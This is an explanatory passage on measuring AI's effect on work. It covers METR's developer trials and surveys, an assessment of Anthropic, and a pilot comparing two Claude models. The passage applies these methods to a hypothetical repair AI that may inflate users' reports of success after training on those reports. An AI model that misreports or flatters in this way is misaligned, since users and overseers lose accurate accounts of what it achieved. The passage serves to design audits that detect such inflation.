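METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The missing programmers and tasks were probably the ones AI would have helped most, so the true time saving was probably larger.

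An audit of the repair AI could have the same problem. If users might have to finish a repair without the AI, those who trust it most may leave the study or avoid entering their hardest repairs. If the AI has been inflating these users' reports, the audit will most likely be missing the sessions that would reveal it.

Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on unchecked estimates. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could view the public output of two of them and concluded that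 both had overstated the change.

In a later METR investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff made an even larger claim. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, so not all of the difference is error. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the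 published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If people won't work without AI, a developer can compare two AIs instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because the researchers chose the task, participants couldn't withhold tasks they didn't want to do without the better model.

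For the repair AI, the developer could give users the same faulty system and randomly assign each of them the version of the AI from before or after it was trained on users' reports. If the later version raises reports by 0.20 but success by only 0.05, training has added 0.15 of inflation. No user has to work without the AI, but this comparison can't detect inflation that both versions share.
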